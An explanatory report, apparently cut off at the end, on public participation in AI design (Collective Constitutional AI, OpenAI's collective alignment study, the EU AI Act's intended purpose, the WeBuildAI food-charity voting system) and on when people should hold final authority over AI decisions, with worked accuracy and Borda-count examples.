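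Some decisions about training are also concrete to the people they affect. An artist can have a view on whether a company may train a model on her pictures without paying, even if she doesn't know how the model will be used. Suresh and colleagues mention UbuntuAI, an exploratory project in which African artists would build a shared dataset of their work, license it and receive payment. They consider it one of the few examples that push against the ceiling on participation, partly because it deals with a single domain.

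Elmqvist and colleagues reach a similar practical conclusion. They argue that training a general-purpose model can cost more than a billion dollars, which rules out any community-based process, so they concentrate on systems that people build on top of such models. They also describe a project in which many contributors with no formal training helped produce translation systems for more than 30 African languages. Participation can evidently grow large, but these contributors shared one well-defined task.

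### Ratings, rules and red teams

Suresh and colleagues examined the main channels through which people outside a development team influence general-purpose models. The most common is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters, usually contractors or online workers, compare two answers and mark the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then trains the main model further, using those predictions as the reward.

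Each rater decides only which of two answers is better. Together, raters may decide more than that. Enni and colleagues quote an Anthropic paper whose researchers let their raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". But a rater can't see how a choice will affect the finished model, and has no influence over the model's purpose or data.

Public rule-making gives people a say in the wording of principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft a constitution, a set of written principles for training a model. Participants voted on candidate principles and could submit their own, and the principles with broad support went into the text. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that this text partly overlapped with the company's existing constitution. Anthropic then trained a model on the public version. In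 *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) found that this model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's principles and had similar ability in language and maths.

The participants' text went into the training of a model, which makes this more than a survey. Still, Anthropic left out principles on which people disagreed, such as those on whether a model should put the individual or the collective good first, so the public settled only questions on which it mostly agreed already. Participants also had no vote on what data to use, what the model was for or whether to release it. Other experiments gave people even less influence. OpenAI funded a series of projects on "democratic inputs", and Suresh and colleagues found that many such efforts produced statements of public opinion with no guidance on how to use them.

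In red teaming, outside experts try to make a model fail. It makes better use of professional knowledge because a pharmacist, for example, can look for fatal dosing errors. But the developer chooses the experts and the areas they test, and then decides whether to fix the problems they find.

### What developers changed in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 OpenAI reported pilot studies with around 1,000 people and said it wanted much broader public input into the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports the results of a study of similar size in August. The participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time.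 Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret. OpenAI selected the prompts, and its ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, which may have brought its rankings closer to the participants'. The participants also didn't read the Model Spec, so the figure doesn't show that they endorsed it.

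OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals and, after an internal review, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not take the final proposals back to the participants. It also said that proposals to change higher-authority rules were less likely to succeed, so the public has the least influence over the rules that adopters can't override. OpenAI said in March 2026 that any employee may propose a change to the Model Spec and that staff from several departments approve the final version.

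In late 2025, Anthropic surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans, 64 per cent of whom feared that AI would cause job losses (Anthropic, 2026). A company can learn a lot from such a survey, but these respondents did not draft anything, unlike the 1,000 people who took part in 2023.

Developers have reasons for keeping the final decision. OpenAI argues that people who judge single answers don't see risks that appear only at scale, such as political persuasion aimed at millions of users. It also doesn't want to train models to decide whom to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, so it tries to set few hard rules and leave the rest adjustable. The published document at least helps outsiders tell whether odd behaviour is a mistake or a policy.

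The argument for adjustable defaults is good. A binding vote by 1,000 people would impose their preferences on a hospital that none of them had heard of, and the hospital is better off with a default it can change. This is close to Suresh and colleagues' view of context. But the argument doesn't answer their complaint about power, since the company still decides which rules can't be changed.

### Foundation, subfloor and surface

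Suresh and colleagues propose that most participation should happen in two layers above the general-purpose model, which they call the foundation. The first layer, the subfloor, consists of shared data, tools, rules and audits for one field, such as healthcare or journalism. Non-profits, unions, local governments or community groups would mostly own it. The second layer, the surface, is a particular use in a particular place.

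Their clearest example is software that transcribes a medical consultation and drafts a note for the patient's record. It may transcribe a dialect incorrectly or reproduce a stereotype about a group of patients. Some patients won't want it used during their consultation.

| Layer | Who decides | What they decide about note-taking |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | The developer | What the basic model can do, and how to respond to demands from the other layers |
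| Subfloor | Patient organisations, with clinical, legal and privacy experts | Which dialects to collect, which risks to audit, and guidelines for use |
| Surface | A clinic's staff and patients | Whether to use the software, how patients opt out, and which local checks to add |

In the example, an organisation in a mostly Black community records speakers of African American Language, and Black midwives help identify the errors that matter in maternity care. An organisation of Asian-American immigrants contributes speech in other accents and flags mental health as a risk. Together they fine-tune one speech model and audit it for both sets of problems.

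A single clinic inherits the speech model, the audit results and the guidelines. It then has to check the software against its own procedures and patients, and can still refuse to use the software.

Pooling test results matters because a single clinic may have too few cases to find a problem. Suppose the software makes a serious error in 5 per cent of consultations with speakers of some dialect, and a clinic tests it in 20 such consultations. The chance that the clinic sees no serious error is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. If 50 clinics each run 20 tests and pool the results, they have 1,000 consultations and should expect about 50 serious errors.

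The clinic also inherits any flaws in the foundation. An audit may stop being valid when the developer updates the model, and a dialect that no organisation recorded remains untested. Suresh and colleagues admit that they haven't worked out who should be responsible when a harmful error passes through all three layers. They also worry that this arrangement would burden patient groups with work, and that a subfloor with a very large remit could become another distant central body.

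Suresh and colleagues' three cases, on note-taking, journalism and card fraud, are hypothetical. The researchers based them on existing uses of language models and discussed each with an expert in the field, but nobody had built the arrangements they describe.

### Attempts at newsrooms and an encyclopedia

Several of the same researchers then tried to start a subfloor in journalism. Tseng and colleagues planned to build a working demonstration of a journalist-led language model using newsrooms' own data, but found that they first needed to know what would make newsrooms invest in such a model or trust each other enough to share it. So they interviewed 20 reporters, editors, executives and others, and showed them an invitation to join a "Newsroom Tooling Alliance", which the interviewees knew was fictional. The project produced a proposal for how journalists might organise and use their own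 model. Tseng and colleagues also described an industry with shrinking resources, in which some publishers had signed deals with AI companies and others were suing them.

By 2026 the ambition had become more modest. *Flipping the Script on AI in Newsrooms* (2026), from the Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign, describes a meeting of around 40 journalists, researchers and organisers at Brown University that April. They considered shared tools easier to build and adopt than models of their own. One example was LibreChat, an open-source chat program that a newsroom can connect to its archive and supply with its own instructions. This gives newsrooms a say in the tool but leaves the underlying model to its developer.

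Union contracts may be the most established part of a subfloor in journalism. The NewsGuild, an American media union, has secured provisions on AI in 67 collective agreements, including some that allow AI to assist journalists but not to generate original work. This approach resembles that of the Scandinavian unions of the 1970s. The contracts govern how AI may be used, so they don't require access to the model.

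At the surface layer, Enni and colleagues worked with a Nordic online encyclopedia on a chatbot that answers from its articles. The chatbot was already meant to keep to the source material, defer to the user on questions outside the encyclopedia's scope and prefer directly relevant material. In late 2025 four senior editors discussed a prototype. They worried that it would bring up outdated articles, and that its formal tone didn't suit the site's main users, who are young and non-academic readers. The editors clearly had an idea of the right tone but could not turn it into rules.

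At a second workshop in spring 2026, the editors therefore annotated and edited text that a language model had generated, and discussed their reasons. From this they drafted an "editorial standard", which the technical team can translate into instructions, filters or training, and the editors can revise later. This is design input from people who answer for the product, but the workshops didn't include the young readers, so the editors had to speak for them.

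An adopter can also decide that the available adaptations aren't enough. The Norwegian encyclopedia Store Norske Leksikon experimented with its own chatbot but chose not to launch it because it judged that current models "hallucinate too much" (make things up).

### Intended purpose under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) bases many duties on a system's "intended purpose". This is the use, including its context and conditions, that the provider specifies in instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. If the intended purpose is on the Act's high-risk list, the provider has to manage the risks, document and test the system, and design it for human oversight.

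This scheme doesn't suit a general-purpose model well because its developer hasn't specified a high-risk use. The Act therefore gives the developer separate duties, with some exemptions for open models. The duties include telling businesses that build on the model about its capabilities and limits, and publishing a summary of the training content. Whoever gives the model a high-risk purpose has the heavier duties.

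If the city housing office builds its own tool for ranking emergency housing applications on a general-purpose model, it is the tool's provider from the start. If it buys a finished general-purpose chatbot and makes it do the ranking, it falls under Article 25 of the Act, under which anyone who changes an existing system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as the provider. The office would probably count as the provider even if it had only written some instructions for the chatbot. A hospital that used the same chatbot to reword appointment letters would normally remain a deployer, with fewer duties. For a bank, the high-risk list includes judging whether a person is creditworthy but explicitly excludes detecting financial fraud, even though Suresh and colleagues worry about discrimination there.

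An organisation also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system or substantially modifies one. Fine-tuning a general-purpose model can make an organisation the provider of a new general-purpose model. The European Commission suggests in its July 2025 guidelines that this happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training, which few hospitals or housing offices will come close to using.

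Placing the duties on the adopter makes sense because it knows the setting and the developer doesn't. But the adopter has the least access to the model. Article 25 partly compensates for this by requiring the original provider of a system to cooperate and hand over the necessary information. This requirement doesn't apply if the provider has clearly stated that the system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A careful developer has good reason to put this in its terms, so the adopter should check them before building anything.

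### A procedure for the adopter

An adopter can make up for some of the missing context in four steps.

1. Name the use and the users. "Draft a note of a routine outpatient appointment, for the doctor who held it to correct and sign" is a use, and "help with documentation" is not. Hutka (2024), in *Designing AI to Think With Us, Not For Us*, describes a study in which a team that started only from users' problems came up with ideas such as predicting sedation doses for intensive-care patients on ventilators, which would need extremely high accuracy. A list of what AI systems can do helped the team find ideas that were both useful and feasible.

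2. Test on local cases. The hospital should include the difficult ones, such as consultations with an interpreter, and the people who do the work should judge the results. They should mark up real drafts, since the encyclopedia's editors found it hard to state their standards in the abstract. The size of the test limits what it can prove. If 100 representative notes contain no serious error, the hospital can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3 per cent, which may or may not be good enough.

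3. Forbid uses that nobody has tested. A doctor who finds that the note-taking software can summarise will sooner or later paste in some test results and ask for a diagnosis. The interface can prevent part of this by accepting only recorded consultations. A written rule has to cover the rest, and staff need a way to propose a new use and have it tested. In the EU there is also a legal reason for strictness, because an improvised use may turn the hospital into the provider of a high-risk system.

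4. Agree with the developer on faults and updates. The contract should name who receives a report of a fault, how soon they must respond and whether they will warn other adopters. It should also require notice before the model changes, and let the hospital keep the old version long enough to repeat its local test on the new one. A small clinic may have no power to get such terms by itself, so it may have to negotiate through a hospital group or a professional body. If the developer still refuses, the clinic can keep its test cases and rerun them every week, and stop using the software if the results get worse.

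## Choosing who has a say in the design and what they can decide

Once an adopter has named a use, it can start looking for the people that use will affect and ask them to help with the design. Their role can range from a two-hour interview to control of the whole project. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) compared nine traditions of involving people, from participatory design to voting theory, and identified four choices that people have to make in every project: why to involve others, whom to involve, what to let them decide, and what form their involvement should take.

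They also distinguish four degrees of participation. Applied to the city housing office that wants to rank applications for emergency housing, the degrees might look like this:

| Degree | What people do | In the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | State their preferences | Applicants answer a survey on which needs should count most |
| Inclusion | Discuss options that the team has drawn up | Applicants and caseworkers debate three draft ranking rules |
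| Collaboration | Help create the options | They write draft rules with the developers, and the office picks one |
| Ownership | Run the process and decide its outcome | An assembly of applicants and tenants decides how to proceed and whether to have a ranking at all |

Delgado and colleagues don't claim that every project should aim for ownership. A project can also give people a lot of power in one respect and little in another. A binding vote on whether to install the system takes each voter a minute and could end the project, while a month of workshops on screen layout decides much less.

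### The four choices

Advocates of participation still argue, as the Scandinavian designers did, that people's knowledge makes a system better and that people have a right to a say regardless. Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues (2024) rely on both arguments in *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance*. Which argument the housing office accepts matters when time runs short. If it involves applicants only for their knowledge, it can stop once the interviews bring up nothing new, but that isn't a reason to stop if applicants have a right to a say. "Better" can also mean more profitable or easier to defend in public, and the participants may not share those goals.

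Teams tend to choose participants by convenience. One researcher admitted to Delgado and colleagues that the project team had started with the people it could easily contact and had left out those the system was supposed to benefit.

The biggest decision a project can open to participants is whether it goes ahead at all. Other fields sometimes do this. Jauhar and colleagues point out that an Indian law of 2013 requires 80 per cent of affected families to consent before the state acquires land for a private company. People can also refuse individually, and *Power to the People?* (2022) notes that staying away can be a form of participation. But a team that counts only the people who turned up will not notice those who refused by staying away.

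A survey or poll reaches many people cheaply but records only what they think at that moment. Supporters of deliberation prefer to bring a small group together with experts, so members can hear the arguments and change their minds. Participatory designers go further and have people build prototypes or act out a day's work with the planned system.

### What 80 projects opened to participants

Delgado and colleagues applied these questions to 80 research papers that described participatory work on an AI system. Their main counts were:

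| What the project did | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Let people shape the user interface | 80 |
| Aimed to fit the system to people's preferences and values | 52 |
| Met the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Let people shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Let people shape the model's type, features, objective or thresholds | 8 |
| Involved community members throughout | 3 |
| Let people rule out AI | 0 |

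An applicant for housing would probably care most about the model, since a clearer screen would not make up for missing out on a flat. The model's features are the facts it takes into account, such as the number of children in a family. Its objective is what it is trained to do, perhaps to predict which families would otherwise sleep on the street. The threshold is the score above which the office acts, and moving it by a few points could decide whether a family gets a flat this month.

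The zero in the last row is partly a result of how Delgado and colleagues chose the papers. If participants had persuaded a team not to use AI, the team would be very unlikely to publish a paper about designing an AI system. The sample also came from computing conferences, so it leaves out much of what charities and public agencies do.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a newer collection, catalogued 131 participatory AI projects and recorded every stage at which people took part. They helped to formulate the problem in 85 projects and took part in governance in 72 and evaluation in 57, but they helped to train the model in only 16 and to develop it in 9.

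The rise from 8 of 80 projects to 85 of 131 doesn't show that practice has improved, because Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions and excluded those that just tested a product on users. He warns that his counts describe his collection, not the field. In both counts, few projects opened the model itself to participants, even though Mushkani chose his projects for real influence.

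Researchers blame a lack of time and money. Several of the 12 interviewed by Delgado and colleagues said they had wanted to do more but had to meet targets set by management, publish quickly or find funding for a second year. One said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours". The participatory ceiling described earlier also limits input into general-purpose models, because people can say little about a model with no particular use.

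### Finding people who never use the system

The housing applicant and her children never use the ranking software, so they won't appear in any list of user accounts. They are indirect stakeholders, the term for people who are affected by a system but don't use it. The term comes from value-sensitive design, a method for taking account of people's values when building technology.

A team can look for them by following the system's output forwards and its data backwards. In the housing office, the ranking goes to a caseworker, who offers a flat to one family and not to another. That decision affects both families and the hostel where the second family stays in the meantime. The data leads back to people the office housed years ago and to the caseworkers who wrote the notes. Neither method finds people who never applied, perhaps because they thought they had no chance, so the team would have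 to look for them through schools, food banks and advice centres.

*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) studies people whom a team would mostly find by tracing its data back to the source. It defines "secondary stakeholders" as those who influence AI systems without having a direct contract with one. Someone affected by a system they don't use is not necessarily a secondary stakeholder. For example, a parent scored by a child-welfare algorithm is a primary stakeholder in the paper's terms, because the effect on the parent is direct.

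They interviewed 12 people, three from each of four groups: researchers, developers, activists and data workers, who label, moderate or otherwise supply the material that models learn from. They recruited through researchers' chat groups, activists' mailing lists and moderators' forums, and checked eligibility with a short questionnaire. A housing office could similarly recruit through tenants' associations and shelters, where people already talk to each other.

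One interviewee, whom the researchers call Sabrina, moderates an online community without pay. She knew that companies were training language models on its content, but she could only accept this or leave. Fiona, a paid moderator, didn't realise that her work was training an AI system. Her employer showed her samples at the job interview, but then assigned her gruesome videos from a war in her home country. Falen, who labels therapy sessions for a mental-health company, had a much better experience. She can ask for a different session if one is too distressing.

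Ajmani and colleagues arrange what these people need as a ladder: enough information, then the chance to agree or refuse, and finally some power over the result. Someone can't skip a step, because consent without information isn't real consent. Sabrina had only information, and Fiona had hardly any. Twelve interviews can't show how common such experiences are, and activists' mailing lists probably attract more dissatisfied people than satisfied ones. The ladder is still useful for checking an invitation to a design workshop, because the organisers may invite people without telling them what the system does or letting them change it.

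Teams often use stand-ins instead of finding the people they represent. Delgado and colleagues found projects in which teachers stood in for children and actors for patients. One technology company used its own employees to represent customers of similar background. Teachers know a good deal about children, but mainly about how they behave when a teacher is present.

### WeBuildAI: letting models of people vote

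A team that brings different groups together has to decide what to do when they disagree. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried to turn such a disagreement directly into a working rule. They spent a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food from shops and other donors. For each donation, a dispatcher chooses a recipient organisation, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives the food there.

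Dispatchers had to place over 100 donations each on a busy day, and 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the food. Food Rescue Hero's *harnessing data for fairer food distribution* gives one reason for this uneven distribution. A hurried dispatcher may pick the first organisation that answers the phone, which favours those that can afford to have someone answer it.

The charity wanted software to recommend recipients, but its staff didn't know how to balance need against distance. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers' time. It also favours wealthier areas, because that is where many donors are. Lee and colleagues recruited people from the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations, and proceeded as follows:

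1. Each participant saw 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which should get the food. The recipients differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty rate and weeks since the last donation.
2. Software worked out how much weight the participant seemed to give each factor. The resulting model scores a recipient by multiplying each factor by its weight and adding up the results.
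3. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. They then compared the two models and chose the one that represented them better.
4. For each new donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible recipients, and a vote combines the rankings.
5. A dispatcher sees the top twelve, with an explanation of each, and makes the decision.

Of the 15 people who completed all the sessions, 10 chose the model trained on their answers and 5 chose their own rules. The method affected what they seemed to want. One staff member's written rules favoured poor areas, but her answers to the pairs favoured short journeys, because the pairs reminded her of her daily work. She chose the trained model because she thought it was more practical. A man from a recipient organisation chose his own rules because he thought a policy should start from principles, even though they predicted only 76 per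 cent of his later answers and the trained model predicted 90 per cent.

### A Borda count with three voters

The models vote by Borda count, which gives each option points based on its place in a voter's ranking. With three options, the first choice gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the last gets 0. With *m* options, the option in place *k* gets *m* − *k* points.

Suppose that three pantries could take a carload of bread. One is near the donor, one is at a middling distance, and one is far away in the poorest area. The voters are the models of a staff member, a pantry manager and a volunteer. In this invented example, they give these points:

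| | Staff member | Pantry manager | Volunteer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near pantry | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Middle pantry | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Far pantry | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

If only the models' first choices counted, the result would be a three-way tie. The Borda count selects the middle pantry, which no model ranks last.

Participants also had to decide how much each group's vote should count. All but one thought the weight should depend on a group's role. On average they gave the charity's staff 46 per cent of the votes, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Even the donors thought they should have little influence, since their part ends when the food leaves the building.

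With these weights, and without the donors, the near pantry in the example gets 2 × 46 = 92 points. The middle one gets 46 + 24 + (2 × 19) = 108, and the far one gets (2 × 24) + 19 = 67. The middle pantry still ranks first, but the near one moves from last place to second. This could matter because the dispatcher chooses from a list and doesn't have to take the top entry.

### What the participants and the charity made of it

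All the participants told Lee and colleagues that involving several groups made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer or more trustworthy. Some liked the Borda count because it resembled democratic voting, although three had trouble thinking of an alternative. Eight came to view the charity more favourably, some because they had learned how hard the decisions were.

One volunteer, by contrast, trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, though she still thought the algorithm was fair. She had learned something about how the charity made decisions, so her loss of trust does not necessarily mean the method failed.

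The staff also discovered that they had been applying different rules, with some preferring medium-sized organisations and others large ones. They had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied widely. One staff member wondered whether she had been listening mainly to the people who complain. Almost everyone was glad that a dispatcher would make the final choice. A dispatcher might know, for example, that the people at one organisation love peaches and bake pies with them.

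*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) argues that adding up individual preferences, as these methods do, is not enough for democratic control of an algorithm. The food charity's models can only rank recipients, so a participant who thinks the charity should buy a van and stop worrying about volunteers' driving time cannot vote for that. The criticism is right about the vote but less so about the whole project, because Lee and colleagues took the factors from earlier interviews with stakeholders and held a workshop on how to combine the models. Even so, they kept only the most frequently mentioned factors for which reliable data existed.

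People's preferences also change, but a stored model of them stays the same until someone retrains it. A researcher on another allocation system told Delgado and colleagues that participants' priorities often changed during the exercise. The method probably works best for a decision that comes up many times, has options people can compare and involves only a handful of factors. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests a similar vote for AI systems assembled from models that different groups contribute, but does not test it.

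### Objections and replies

Critics of participation in AI often support the idea but object to how organisations carry it out. Mona Sloane and colleagues, whose work Delgado and colleagues draw on, distinguish between participation as work, as consultation and as justice. An organisation can consult people and then claim credit for participation as justice. The housing office might sign a contract for its ranking software, ask a few applicants about the wording on the screen and then tell the city council that it had involved the public. *The Right to AI* (2025), which examines nine participatory projects, finds that late consultation often seems tokenistic because the basic decisions have already been made.

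Delgado and colleagues disagree with the researcher who thought that offering people two hours was better than nothing. They argue that a token exercise can use up people's time and take the place of a more serious one. They want each project team to specify how much decision-making power participants will have. Mushkani proposes recording at least the stage at which people took part, which groups they came from, which decisions they influenced and how their input became a decision. The housing office could keep such a record and still share no power, but the council would see from it that the applicants had influenced only the wording.

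Participation is also work, and it is often unpaid. Sabrina's moderation improves models that companies sell, but she gets nothing from them. Lee and colleagues paid participants $10 an hour, so someone who attended four sessions of an hour or slightly more earned roughly $45 over the year. Organisations can pay more, and should also cover childcare and lost wages if they want people on low incomes to come. Money solves only part of the problem, though. Fiona had a wage but no say in what she watched or what the company did with her work.

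People who volunteer for such projects are rarely typical. All but one of the food charity's participants were white, and of the 16 who answered a survey about themselves, 14 had at least a bachelor's degree. Lee and colleagues said this reflected the city's volunteers and charity staff, and planned to recruit more people from minorities. Supporters of deliberation favour random selection, but people with two jobs can still decline. A small project may do better to recruit deliberately from the groups with most to lose, without claiming that they represent the whole public.

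Some developers doubt that ordinary people understand AI well enough to help design it. Researchers told Delgado and colleagues that participants had no idea how the technology worked or could not foresee the effects of a design choice. This is a problem when the question is what a model can do, because participants may ask for something impossible or reject something useful because they distrust AI in general. But developers misjudge things too, as Google did with the light and the internet connections in the Thai clinics. A team can explain the technical limits and ask people about what they know, such as which mistakes would hurt them.

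The food charity shows that this can work. None of its participants had a background in programming, yet the models trained on their answers typically predicted close to nine in ten of their later choices. Accuracy ranged from 56 per cent, barely better than chance, to 94 per cent. For the person whose trained model was least accurate, written rules did much better, at 80 per cent. Lee and colleagues warn that their models used only eight to ten factors, and that people would need new kinds of help to judge a model with hundreds.

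The most difficult objection is that experts who speak for other people may not want what those people want. The food charity's staff had the most votes and gave travel time more weight than most other factors. Short trips make their jobs easier because they have to find drivers. The people who eat the food had no votes, and staff of the recipient organisations represented them. Lee and colleagues explained that these people generally don't know how the food reaches them and that the charity had no contact details for them.

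In the charity's defence, its staff know the whole operation, and the other groups chose to give them the largest share. But the people who eat the food had no part in that choice. Lee and colleagues intended to include the charity's clients in a later version. The software shows the dispatcher how each group ranks a recipient, so disagreements between staff and volunteers stay visible. An organisation that uses professionals as representatives can also keep disagreements visible by recording the professionals' views separately from those of the people they speak for. It can also ask a few of those people whether the professionals represented them accurately.

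### Whether participation improves the outcome

There is reasonable evidence that participation makes people more willing to accept a system. The food charity's participants said so, although they were volunteers who had spent hours on the project and knew the researchers. A lack of participation can also lead people to reject a system. Lee and colleagues cite software for setting school start times in Boston. Its developers designed it to reduce racial disparities but overlooked things that mattered to families. Families objected, and the city did not adopt it.

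Acceptance is a poor measure of quality, because people can be satisfied with a bad system. Lee and colleagues therefore ran their algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with those the dispatchers had made:

| | Dispatchers | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index: 0 is equal, 100 means one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
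| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In a simulation, the algorithm spread donations more evenly, sent more of them to poorer areas and slightly shortened the typical trip. Nobody had to accept the food or drive it anywhere, and the simulation included only some of the practical limits that dispatchers face. More importantly, it compared the participatory algorithm with busy people, not with an algorithm designed by experts alone. Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index of 32, so a more equal distribution doesn't require participation. An expert's algorithm that gave extra weight to poverty and to the time since the last donation might have done as well.

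Anthropic came closer to the right comparison by training one model on a public constitution and another on the company's own principles. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias. But this is a single experiment, and its participants agreed to principles without designing a system for a particular job.

Most of the remaining evidence comes from case studies. Elmqvist and colleagues conclude from their cases that involving people early reduces later costs, but one of those cases, a system for farmers, had no long-term evaluation. Ajmani and colleagues mention a study in which parents helped researchers understand the possible shortcomings of a child-welfare algorithm, but finding a fault improves the outcome only if somebody fixes it. A better test would have two teams build the same system, one with the affected people and one without, and compare the errors and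 complaints after a year of use.

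## Deciding when a person should have the final say

Even a system that its users helped to design will sometimes be wrong, so the deployer has to decide whether and when a person can overrule it. Almost all the food charity's participants wanted a dispatcher to make the final choice, but that doesn't show whether the food goes to better places when one does. Some arguments about final authority depend on how well people and machines perform, which researchers can measure, while others would still hold if the machine were more accurate.

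### Arguments that depend on performance

People often have information that the model lacks. The food charity's dispatcher knows who bakes peach pies, and a doctor can see that a patient who says she feels fine is clutching her side. This extra information favours giving a person the final say only if it improves decisions more often than it distorts them. A caseworker who has met a housing applicant has more information than the ranking software, but some of it, such as whether the applicant was polite, can distort her decision.

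A person can also stop a mistake before it spreads. Suppose an update makes the housing office's software treat a blank income field as a high income, pushing every applicant who left it blank down the list. A caseworker who sees three destitute families near the bottom in one morning will probably ask why. Last year's accuracy figures would not reflect the new fault, so this argument for giving a person the final say has some force even for very accurate systems. But a manager who checked the rankings every evening might also catch the problem, without anyone approving each case.

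But people also turn right answers into wrong ones. Overriding the system's output helps only if the system was wrong and the person is right. People are also slow. Kandikatla and Radeljić, who favour human oversight, accept that it causes delays and could get in the way in a medical emergency.

People are also inconsistent. The food charity's staff applied different rules, so a pantry's chances depended partly on who was working that day. Software with fixed rules would treat the same donation the same way every time, but a language model may not. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 100 cases adapted from real questions between doctors and specialists. When they changed details that should not have affected the advice, every model did worse.

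### Arguments that would survive a better machine

When the housing office refuses a family a flat, it must be able to tell them who made the decision and why. Software can't appear before a tribunal, pay compensation or lose its job, so some person has to answer for the decision. Billings based his axiom about the pilot on a similar premise. The premise holds however accurate the software becomes, but it doesn't show that a person must approve each case. The manager who chose the software and set its rules could answer for the refusals, much as a hospital answers for a faulty scanner.

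Some people think anyone who is judged is owed a human judgement. A person can listen to the family, understand what a refusal would mean for them and perhaps make an exception. The family could reasonably want this even if they knew the software made fewer mistakes. The claim is weaker when the decision depends on a plain fact. A woman who has a mammogram probably cares more about whether the reader finds a cancer than about whether the reader is a person or software. And a caseworker who signs 200 refusals in a morning hasn't really judged anyone. An office that can't give every applicant a proper hearing might do better to let the software make the first decision and have a person hear every appeal.

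Even with a better machine, another argument against giving a person final authority is that the person may be there mainly to take the blame. Kandikatla and Radeljić mention the "moral crumple zone", a phrase that compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A radiologist who has 30 seconds for each image will miss some of the software's errors. If the hospital then holds her responsible, the developer and the managers who set her pace escape blame. Kandikatla and Radeljić also quote Green's 2022 argument that human oversight policies "legitimize government uses of faulty and controversial algorithms". An agency that would otherwise have to reject a bad system can buy it and promise that somebody will check the results.

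Both objections apply to people who must oversee a system but lack the time, information or power to do it. They are reasons against giving someone the final say in name only, and they leave open whether a real final say would be worth having.

### When review improves accuracy

A deployer can estimate whether case-by-case review makes decisions more accurate from three numbers:

- *a* is the share of cases in which the AI is right.
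- *d* is the share of the AI's errors that the person corrects.
- *o* is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the person wrongly overturns.

The final decision is right if the AI was right and the person left its output alone, or if the AI was wrong and the person corrected it. So:

final accuracy = *a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

Without review, accuracy is *a*. Review raises it only if the corrections, (1 − *a*)*d*, outnumber the wrong overrides, *ao*, so *d*/*o* must be greater than *a*/(1 − *a*).

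Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the AI's errors (*d* = 0.5) and overturns one in 20 of its correct outputs (*o* = 0.05). If the AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 50 of the 100 errors and overturns 45 correct outputs, which raises accuracy from 0.90 to 0.905. If the AI is right in 980 cases, the same reviewer corrects only 10 errors and overturns 49 correct outputs, which lowers accuracy from 0.98 to 0.941.

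The reviewer is as skilled as before but has fewer errors to find and more correct outputs to wrongly overturn. This reviewer's *d*/*o* is 10, so review stops helping once the AI is right in more than about 91 per cent of cases. At 98 per cent, a reviewer who still caught half of the errors could overturn no more than about one correct output in 100 without doing more harm than good.

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, which is often wrong. Suppose that missing an AI error costs ten times as much as a wrong override. For the AI that is right in 980 of 1,000 cases, the comparison becomes:

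| | No review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors that remain | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong overrides | 0 | 49 |
| Accuracy | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Cost, with 10 units for each remaining AI error and 1 for each wrong override | 200 | 149 |

Review is now worth having, even though it makes the decisions less accurate. With these figures, it is worthwhile whenever a missed AI error does more than 4.9 times as much harm as a wrong override.

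A deployer should look at what the overrides do before choosing this ratio. A radiologist who wrongly overturns an all-clear calls a healthy woman back for more tests, but one who wrongly overturns a warning misses a cancer, which is as bad as any miss by the software. The hospital should therefore do this calculation separately for warnings and all-clears. It might let one radiologist recall a woman but require two to dismiss a warning.

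This example is only an illustration. It assumes that *d* and *o* stay the same as the AI improves, but a better AI may leave only the errors that are hardest to spot, and people who rarely see an error may stop looking for one. It also ignores the reviewer's time and treats each case as separate from the others. Above all, it assumes that each decision can be checked against a correct answer. A hospital can find out months later whether a woman had cancer, but a housing office has no such test for which family deserved the flat.

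### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and pairs of the two. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper expressed each result as an effect size, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

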